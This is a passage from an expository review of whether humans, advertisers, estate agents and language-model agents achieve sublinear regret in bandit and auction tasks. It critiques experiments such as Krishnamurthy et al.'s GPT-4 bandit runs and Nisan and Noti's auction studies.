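A bigger problem is that there were more squares than choices. If UCL starts with no information about the squares and treats them as unrelated, it tries a new one every time, because an untested square always has the highest score. It would lose about 30 points per choice, or roughly 2,700 in total, and its regret curve would be close to a straight line, even though UCL has proven logarithmic regret. As with any finite record, the shape of the curve over 90 choices can't establish whether someone is a low-regret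 demonstrator, whether it is straight or logarithmic.

The groups may have differed in their beliefs about the grid. A person who notices that neighbouring squares give similar rewards can learn about many squares from one click. Reverdy and colleagues produced both linear and logarithmic regret curves by changing a few settings of their model, and the simulated agent with linear regret treated the squares as unrelated. So a linear curve could come from a poor guess about how the rewards are arranged, even if the person would learn well over a longer run.

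Losses clearly tapered off within 90 choices for about a fifth of these participants. For most of the others, the experiment does not show low regret or sublinear growth, but the task was also too short to show that their regret would have stayed linear.

### Why people keep switching

Suppose a person has found a high-reward arm but keeps returning to a worse one. She may be making random mistakes, she may believe that the rewards change, or she may not have had enough time to learn. If the rewards are fixed, only the last explanation is compatible with low regret.

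The timing of her returns can help distinguish these explanations. If the returns are noise, their frequency depends on the gap and not on how recently she tried the arm. The noisy chooser above would return about once every eight rounds, whether she last pulled the arm two rounds ago or fifty. Raising the stakes should make a noisy chooser return less often.

Someone who believes that rewards change should become more likely to check an arm the longer it has been since she last tried it. If she thinks an arm's mean has a 1 per cent chance of being redrawn each round, then after 69 rounds she should think there is about a 50 per cent chance that it has been redrawn. She might check every 50 rounds. If the rewards are in fact fixed and the gap is 0.2, she loses an average of 0.004 per round for as long as she plays, so her regret is linear even though she is acting sensibly on her beliefs.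 She should stop checking if she is convinced that the rewards are fixed.

If she is still learning, she should mostly try arms she knows little about, and try them less often as she gets to know them. A longer run would show this decline. In the grid experiment, the three explanations are hard to separate because the run was short and participants received no specific information about the structure of the rewards. Some may have suspected that the rewards would shift.

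Other experiments suggest that the apparent noise in people's choices is partly exploration. Reverdy and colleagues describe work by Robert Wilson and others in which people choosing between two arms acted as if they added a bonus to the arm they knew less about, which psychologists call directed exploration. Their choices were also noisy, and both the bonus and the noise depended on how many choices the task allowed. Noise that serves to gather information is called random exploration. These results are evidence against a noise level that stays the same in every task, but they don't show that noise falls to zero during a long task.

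Payoff matching, or choosing arms in proportion to their payoffs, would also make regret linear. Figures in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) allow a rough check. They come from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which groups of eight people played a two-player game for 200 rounds. The players knew all the payoffs and met a random opponent from their group in each round. In one session, a player who chose Up earned 10 if the opponent chose Left and nothing if the opponent chose Right, while a player who chose Down earned 9 or 10.

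The opponents chose Left 68 per cent of the time, so always playing Up would have earned 6.8 per round and always playing Down 9.32. A payoff matcher would have chosen Up 42 per cent of the time, but the players chose it only 11 per cent of the time, which fits softmax with a noise level of about 1.2. One session can't rule out payoff matching elsewhere. The players' average regret was low, at 0.33 per round, or 3.5 per cent of what always playing Down would have earned, but an average over 200 rounds doesn't show whether they chose Up less often as they went on.

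### Advertisers on Bing

Advertisers make far more choices than laboratory subjects, and many use software to make them. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* applies its method, described earlier, to one week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The accounts were all in the same industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour. Each account had many listings, each pairing one advert with a search term. For each listing, the paper finds the value of a click that gives the smallest percentage regret.

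About 30 per cent of the listings in an account could have had almost no regret, or negative regret. Among the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40 per cent, so the average over all listings was about 14 per cent. Bids averaged around 60 per cent of the inferred values. Among listings with some regret, bids tended to be a slightly smaller share of value when regret was higher.

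The authors interpret the listings with near-zero regret as settled and many of the others as still learning. (They put the settled share at half, which doesn't fit their own figure of 30 per cent.) Learning is a plausible explanation, and in one listing with high regret, the advertiser was raising its bid during the week, as if experimenting. But software that never improves would also produce regret, and so would a change in the value of a click, since the method assumes that this value is fixed. The authors suggest such a change to explain the few listings where bids appear to exceed the value of a click.

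This is evidence that some listings could have had low regret during one week. Because each listing has only one regret figure for the whole period, the data don't show whether regret grew sublinearly. A test for learning would need to follow the same listings for longer and check whether the loss per auction kept falling.

Even the weekly figures have the circularity noted earlier, because the method infers both the value of a click and the bidder's regret from the same bids.

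The game above shows how far this can mislead. Suppose the observer didn't know that Up paid 10 when the opponent chose Left, and had to infer that payoff from the players' choices. The observer would choose 13.7, the payoff that minimizes regret, at 0.07 per round. That would overestimate the payoff by 37 per cent and put the players' regret at about a fifth of its true level. This error can be detected because the experiment's real payoffs are known. The advertisers' real values in the Bing data are not, so there is no independent support for either the finding that advertisers bid 60 per cent of their value or the finding that many have almost no regret.

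### Estate agents on Zillow

Most estate agents have no bidding software and little time to spend on bids. In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) studied agents who bid for advertising space on Zillow, an American property website. Between 2014 and 2016, Zillow ran experiments that replaced negotiated contracts with auctions in selected areas. The agents set their own bids, but a tool on the site recommended the bid that would show their adverts to the most people for their budget.

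Jalaly and colleagues looked closely at six active markets. They inferred what an impression (one showing of an advert) was worth to each of 72 agents, then compared the regret from that agent's own bids with the regret from always following the recommendation.

| Compared with always following the recommendation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own bids did worse | 15 | 20.8% |
| Own bids did better | 21 | 29.2% |
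| No difference | 36 | 50% |

The last row includes agents who followed the tool. Agents new to the auctions used the recommended bid for fewer than half of their bid changes, but after five months they used it for nearly all of them. Those who changed their bids most often reached that point after about three months. Jalaly and colleagues conclude that the agents didn't trust the tool at first and sacrificed some of their advertising budgets to test it. They argue that Zillow should have made the recommended bid the default.

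The table only partly supports that conclusion, since 21 of the 36 agents whose results differed did better with their own bids. But Jalaly and colleagues chose each agent's value to minimise the regret from its own bids, so the regret they infer is a lower bound on the true regret, and the comparison tends to favour the agents' own bids. The 15 agents who did worse are therefore stronger evidence than the 21 who did better.

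Budgets make these values even harder to infer. Most agents had small budgets and spent all of them. Suppose an agent spends its whole $9 daily budget on 500 impressions, and no other fixed bid would have bought more. If the agent has no regret when an impression is worth 5 cents, it has none at 50 cents either. It would still want as many impressions as possible and couldn't afford more, so low regret puts no upper limit on the value.

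The move towards the recommended bid shows that the agents experimented less over time, as a learner would, but not that their regret per impression fell towards zero, as sublinear regret requires. The tool didn't account for the difference in traffic between weekdays and weekends, so agents could have done better than the recommended bid by varying their bids over the week. Jalaly and colleagues also found many agents whose regret was high relative to the value of an impression, even at the most favourable value.

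The sample probably also makes estate agents look better than they were. Jalaly and colleagues left out agents who took part only briefly, because there was too little data on them. Frustrated agents were free to leave, so those who stayed long enough to be studied may have been the ones doing well.

### Auctions where the values are known

An experimenter can avoid the circularity by assigning the values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) used data from an experiment in which 120 people played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. The highest bidder got the best of five positions, with a 38 per cent chance of a click, and the lowest bidder got the worst, with a 2 per cent chance.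 Players' pay depended on their final balance.

Half of the groups used the generalised second-price auction, common in online advertising, in which the next-highest bid sets the price a bidder pays per click. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidders pay for the clicks they take away from others, and bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. In each format, the experimenters told half of the groups what a click was worth, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings.

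People learned as they played. Nisan and Noti measured regret for each minute against the best fixed bid for that minute. Regret was higher in the first third of the session than in the last third for every value and every version of the auction, although in one version the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. By the end, players were losing about 15 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

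The loss then seems to have levelled off. Nisan and Noti describe regret as stable in the second half, and players changed their bids more often as the session went on. In the VCG auction, the player's true value is the best fixed bid in every minute, so the losses from each minute add up to total regret. If the loss per minute settles at a positive level, total regret grows linearly. Twenty-five minutes is too short to tell whether the loss would have started falling again, but the second half shows no sign of sublinear growth.

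The averages also don't show how much the players' losses differed. In the second half, players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50 per cent. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so differences in ability can't explain the gap.

Players with low values did badly because they bid too much. If everyone in a VCG auction bids truthfully, the player with a value of 21 gets the worst position, pays nothing and earns 0.42 coins per auction on average. If this player instead outbids the player with a value of 27, the chance of a click rises from 2 to 11 per cent and average income rises to 2.31 coins, but the average payment rises to 2.43, so the player loses 0.12 coins per auction. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players kept trying to win because they found it frustrating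 to keep coming last. Measured in coins, their losses were still higher than other players', but by less than the percentages suggest, because they had less to earn.

In the experiment, the highest-value players had low regret after a period of learning, while the lowest-value players had high regret. The experiment does not establish that regret grew sublinearly for either group.

### Checking the estimates

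Because Nisan and Noti knew the true values, they could test whether an observer who assumes low regret would recover them. They took each player's bids from the second half of the session and chose the value that gave those bids the smallest regret. They compared these estimates with those from methods that assume equilibrium.

| Auction | Method | Typical error in value |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
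| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Second-price | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| Second-price | Best response to the spread of rival bids | 28.9% |
| Second-price | Equilibrium in each auction | 30.6% |

In the VCG auction, assuming low regret did as well as assuming that people bid their true values plus random errors, even though truthful bidding is the best strategy there. In the second-price auction, assuming low regret did somewhat better than both equilibrium methods, but only the difference from the last one was statistically significant. Assuming less about the bidders therefore did not reduce accuracy, but an average error of this size is large for anyone who needs to know what a click is worth.

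The method worked best for players who had low regret. In the VCG auction, its typical error was about 13 per cent for the highest value and about 40 per cent for the lowest. In the second-price auction, its estimates for the lowest-value players averaged 137 per cent of the true value, or about 29 coins instead of 21. This is an example of the circularity, because someone who overbids looks like a competent bidder with a higher value. With field data, an observer would have accepted the higher value and concluded that the player had little regret.

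Jalaly and colleagues attribute the poor estimates of low-value players' values partly to the use of percentage regret, which favours high values. But Nisan and Noti, in the 2018 version of their paper, minimise regret in coins and still overestimate these players' values.

### Allowing for imperfect players

Combining low regret with noisy choice can improve the method. In their paper on quantal regret, Nisan and Noti assume that people are more likely to behave in ways that cause less regret, but not that their regret is as small as possible. For each possible value, the observer calculates the average regret per round, r, that the person would have had if that were their true value, and weights that value by exp(−r/δ). The estimate is the weighted average of the possible values. The parameter δ works like the noise level in softmax, but applies to a whole record of play rather than a single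 choice.

In the earlier game, inferred regret falls by only 0.07 for each unit the unknown payoff rises towards 13.7, then increases by 0.61 for each unit above it. The players' choices are therefore nearly as consistent with payoffs well below 13.7 as with 13.7, but much less consistent with payoffs well above it. With δ = 1/3, the weighted average is about 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

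Nisan and Noti tested this on the advertising auctions and on all 108 sessions of the two-player games, where they hid each of a game's eight payoffs in turn. The table gives typical errors (root mean square), in payoff units for the games and coins for the auctions.

| Data | Equilibrium | Smallest regret | Weighted by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
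| Second-price auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 (two methods) | 8.02 | 5.09 |

The errors are roughly 30 to 37 per cent smaller than those from choosing the value with the smallest regret. In the auctions, the share of estimates within 6 coins of the truth rose from around 60 per cent to 82 per cent.

Some of the improvement in the games may come from what the observer knew in advance. Nisan and Noti considered only payoffs from 0 to 22, and the middle of that range is close to the average payoff, so any method that pulls estimates towards the middle has an advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because errors became large when they gave regret almost no weight, and the method still did well with wider ranges. It was less accurate than choosing the smallest regret only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and only when the observer combined the evidence from both players.

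The success of quantal regret supports a weaker claim than that people have sublinear regret. The formula uses average regret per round, with the same δ for short and long records. It therefore treats someone who loses 3 per cent in every round as equally plausible after 200 rounds and after a million, whereas a low-regret demonstrator's average loss would have to shrink over time.

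## Whether AI agents have sublinear regret

For some AI agents, low regret follows from the code. An observer who knows that a program runs UCB or Thompson sampling on fixed rewards doesn't need to test whether its regret is low. Researchers do have to test other agents. A language model, for example, can read a record of past choices and rewards and name the arm to try next, but it follows no stated rule and comes with no regret bound.

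### Agents that run a bandit algorithm

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes bandit algorithms as common in content recommendation, where the arms might be adverts and the reward a click. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) notes that self-driving laboratories already use algorithms to choose their experiments, though not every such algorithm has a regret guarantee. Bidding software is harder to classify because companies keep it secret.

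An algorithm's proven regret guarantee applies to a deployment only if the deployment meets the theorem's conditions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) lists online recommendation, A/B testing (showing users different versions of a page) and adaptive experiments as systems in which feedback can be noisy, delayed or partial.

Regret can still be sublinear when feedback arrives after a fixed delay. Suppose a shop's software makes 10,000 recommendations a day and learns only overnight which ones led to a sale. If it alternates between two arms with a gap of 0.2, it loses about 1,000 coins on the first day. This loss occurs only once and becomes negligible over a long enough run.

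The delay can still mislead an observer. In the earlier example, an SAE demonstrator dropped an arm after 295 pulls, which implied a gap of 0.50. If the last 100 rewards from each arm hadn't arrived yet, the demonstrator acted on only 195 rewards per arm, and its averages must have differed by about 0.61. An observer who ignores the delay therefore underestimates the gap by about a fifth. Drifting rewards are a bigger problem because no agent can have sublinear regret against a best arm that keeps changing unpredictably at a steady rate.

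Engineers also tune an algorithm's constants for good average results, which can make it explore less. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses UCB with a margin of 0.5·√(ln t/n_i) because it does well on the paper's test problems. This margin suits rewards with a variance of 1/8, but the rewards in one of these problems have a variance of 1. In three of 64 runs of 300 rounds, the algorithm never pulled the best arm in the last 150 rounds. By Fan and Glynn's result on heavy tails, expected regret with two arms and this mismatch would grow roughly like T^0.875, which is only slightly sublinear.

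Some agents combine a language model with a bandit algorithm. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes OLIVIA, which adds a UCB-based rule to a language-model agent to select its actions. Any guarantee for such a rule covers only the actions it can choose from, so if the model never proposes the best one, regret against that action is linear. A language model can also supply prior knowledge to reduce exploration. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that the regret bounds for one such method depend heavily on how accurate that knowledge is.

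### Runs that stop trying the best arm

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore without special training. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of a bandit problem and the record of play so far, and asked for the next choice. In the main problem, one of five arms gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, a gap of 0.2. They ran each combination of model and prompt 10 or 20 times, and most runs lasted 100 rounds.

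The table gives results for GPT-4 and three standard algorithms. Reward is scaled so that always playing a worse arm has an expected reward of 0 and always playing the best arm has an expected reward of 1. A run counts as dropping the best arm if the agent never pulls that arm in the second half of the run.

| Agent | Median reward | Runs that drop the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
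| GPT-4, most helpful prompt | 0.47 | 0% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
| Greedy play | 0.40 | 48% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt has a higher median reward than UCB, even though half of its runs have stopped trying the best arm. This is partly because the median doesn't reflect how badly the worst runs go. The average can also mislead, because exploring lowers reward early on and raises it only later.

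Suppose an agent tries each of the five arms once. In 80 per cent of runs it plays the best arm from then on, and in the other 20 per cent it settles on a worse one. After 100 rounds, a successful run has a regret of 0.8 and a failed one 19.8, for an average of 4.6. UCB's median reward in the table corresponds to a regret of about 9, so the agent seems to be about twice as good as UCB.

But the failed runs keep losing 0.2 per round, so they add 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to expected regret in every round. After 10,000 rounds the agent's expected regret is about 400, while a learner at the Lai–Robbins rate would have about 91. The agent also fails the high-probability definition, because its chance of losing more than, say, 0.1 per round stays at 20 per cent instead of tending to zero.

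Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted runs that dropped the best arm and treated them as a warning of long-term failure. They also ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt 20 times, for 500 rounds each. More than 60 per cent of these runs dropped the best arm, and by the end the average reward was clearly below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. This is strong evidence that the model does not have low regret with that prompt, but it is not proof, because a run might return to the best arm after round 500. The tuned version of UCB above sometimes leaves the best arm for 150 rounds, but it always returns eventually.

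Other prompts led to too much exploration. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each arm instead of naming one, no run dropped the best arm, but the model kept spreading its choices across the arms. With one such prompt, the least-played arm got about 8 per cent of the rounds on average, and this share didn't fall in longer runs of 200 rounds. Each of the four worse arms gets at least that share, so the agent loses at least 0.065 per round, and its regret is linear if the share never falls.

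The only combination that avoided both problems on this bandit was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it dropped the best arm 3 per cent of the time. With the raw list of rewards instead of the summary, the figure rose to 12 per cent. The success therefore depended on the experimenters' program summarising the history, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues say may not be possible in more complex problems.

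With most prompts, GPT-4 did well on an easier problem with four arms and a gap of 0.5, where it behaved much like a greedy algorithm. The definition requires low regret on every instance of a class, so success on easy instances isn't enough.

### When the model sees every option's result

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results, mostly from a different task, in which the model received the loss of every option after each round, including those it hadn't chosen. The model didn't need to explore in this task, so its results there don't show whether it would explore in a bandit problem.

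"Do LLM Agents Have Regret?" uses two tests for sublinear regret over a finite number of rounds. The first counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next, and the second fits a power curve to total regret and checks whether the exponent is below 1. GPT-4 and several other models passed in most settings, including repeated games against other models. But an agent whose average regret falls steadily towards 0.02 would also pass the first test, even though its total regret grows linearly.

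In the longest runs, of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received running totals instead of the full history. When costs were drawn at random from fixed distributions, its regret grew as the number of rounds raised to a power of about 0.85, compared with 0.6 to 0.64 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard no-regret algorithm. Halving the average regret takes about a hundred times as many rounds with an exponent of 0.85, but only about six times as many with 0.6.

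GPT-4 failed to show sublinear regret when losses were chosen to exploit it. In one test with two options, whichever option the model currently favoured had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of 0. The two losses add up to 10 each round, so one of the options has an average loss of at most 5 per round. A model that puts all its probability on one option each round loses 10 every time, so its regret is at least 5 per round. In this test and one with noisy alternating losses, Park and colleagues couldn't reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

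Summarizing the history didn't always help. In a sequence where the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same, GPT-4 did very well with the full history and much worse with totals, which don't show the order of events.

### Newer models and the wording of the task

Later studies found similar failures in small open models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on 64 bandit problems, each with ten arms and 50 rounds. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the arms on average, and few new ones after the first ten rounds.

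Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a 500-round bandit. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, and did 20 runs per setting.

| Method | Regret after 500 rounds | Runs that drop the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
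| Greedy play | 48.5 | 46.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 1.1% |

At temperature 0, the model played the best arm in exactly 10 per cent of rounds and dropped it in 90 per cent of runs. These figures fit an agent that picks one arm at the start and never switches, which is worse than greedy play. A high temperature prevented this, but the model then kept playing worse arms in about a third of rounds and gave more invalid answers.

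DORA is a program added to the model. It prompts the model for several candidate actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording, and picks one at random, favoring high scores. In the bandit test, it favors high scores more strongly as the run goes on, following a fixed schedule. The model and DORA therefore produce the low regret together.

It also doesn't show that regret is sublinear. The schedule depends on the fraction of the horizon that has passed, so a run ten times as long has a random phase ten times as long. Unless the model's scores separate the arms more sharply in longer runs, regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

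A language model's choices also depend on what the arms are called. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. Each condition had ten runs, and the models were given a summary of past rewards. The simplest version had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to find the best. Some runs labelled the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with the top and bottom labels swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the largest possible regret. UCB1, which ignores labels, had a regret of 0.15.

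| Model | Random labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

For a language model, an instance therefore has to include the wording as well as the rewards. Qwen's zero regret with correct labels is like that of the earlier learner that always plays the first arm, and doesn't show that the model learned from its rewards.

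Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every mean reward, which made all the rewards negative but left the gaps unchanged. The models then explored much more, whereas a standard bandit learner would behave the same way with or without the shift. An observer who treats long exploration as evidence of a small gap would therefore infer smaller gaps after the shift, even though the gaps hadn't changed.

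Karim and Keon tested larger commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the record of past choices and readings in each prompt. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant, or its simulated equivalent, among 160,000 candidates. On the simulated problem, Opus 4.7 used 75 per cent of its measurements on candidates it had already chosen, Sol 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 per cent. A simple scripted rule used 24 per cent this way and made a better final choice than any of the five models tested.

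This experiment scores the final choice, not the total loss along the way, so it doesn't measure regret. As in the grid experiment with people, there were more options than trials, so even a proven bandit algorithm could do badly. The experiment does show that newer models can still divide their trials poorly. The three models that repeated themselves most did so less often when the experimenters gave them a list of untried candidates.

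### Training models to explore

Researchers have also tried to reduce these failures through training. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning, and the models then explored more, though still not optimally. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model play many runs and trains it to imitate the runs with the lowest regret. It repeats this process several times and reports improvements in models up to GPT-4o mini.

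Selecting runs by regret can favor lucky ones. With two arms, a model that guesses at the start and never switches has zero regret in half of its runs, and the method would keep those runs. The trained models reportedly balance exploration and exploitation better, so they evidently learn more than guessing. But even with lower average regret, they could still settle on the wrong arm in some runs.

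Chen and colleagues checked for this directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on runs of 50 rounds, then tested them for 300 rounds on 64 five-armed bandit problems. The models saw each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The table shows the larger model's results on problems like those it trained on.

| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on best arm | Runs that drop the best arm |
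|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB with the tuned margin | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
| Greedy play | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Training raised the average reward to the level of the standard algorithms, but it also introduced runs in which the agent drops the best arm. The counts are small, since 9.4 per cent is six runs and UCB's 4.7 per cent is three. Because the arms' means were drawn at random, some of these runs may have settled on an arm almost as good as the best. High average reward over 300 rounds does not rule out this failure, since greedy play earned slightly more than Thompson sampling but dropped the best arm in a quarter of its runs.

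The model's written reasoning gives a better reason to expect lasting failures. The version rewarded for matching UCB nearly always cited a margin of C·√(ln(n_i + 1)/n_i), which uses n_i instead of the round number t inside the logarithm, so the margin stays the same while an arm goes unplayed.

Suppose one arm gives no reward on its only pull, another arm averages 1, and C is 0.5. Under the correct formula, the first arm's score keeps rising, and the agent tries it again after about 125 rounds. Under the model's formula, the score stays at 0.42 forever. An agent that followed this rule exactly would sometimes stop pulling the best arm permanently, so its regret would be linear. The model sometimes departs from the rule, but in more than 86 per cent of those cases it plays the arm with the highest average.

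A run that never drops the best arm isn't necessarily a success either. The untrained model never dropped the best arm in any run, but it still played other arms more than a third of the time. In the same test, ε-greedy play with a fixed ε of 0.1 also never dropped the best arm, though its regret is linear.

### How many runs a test would need

A model might have a substantial failure rate even if none of its observed runs fails. If none of ten runs fails, a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent is consistent with the data at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 64 runs, the limit is 4.6 per cent. If 4.6 per cent of runs settled on an arm with a gap of 0.2, expected regret would grow by about 0.009 per round indefinitely.

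The definition also concerns how the failure rate changes with the horizon, so testing a single horizon isn't enough. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail at 10,000 rounds, an experimenter would need about 300 runs without a failure, which would take 3 million calls to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made about 200,000 calls for their GPT-3.5 experiments and 50,000 for GPT-4. If each prompt contains the full history, the prompts also get longer as the run goes on, so the total text the model reads grows with the square of the run's length. Summarizing the history avoids most of that growth, but the experiment then tests the model together with a program that keeps its records.
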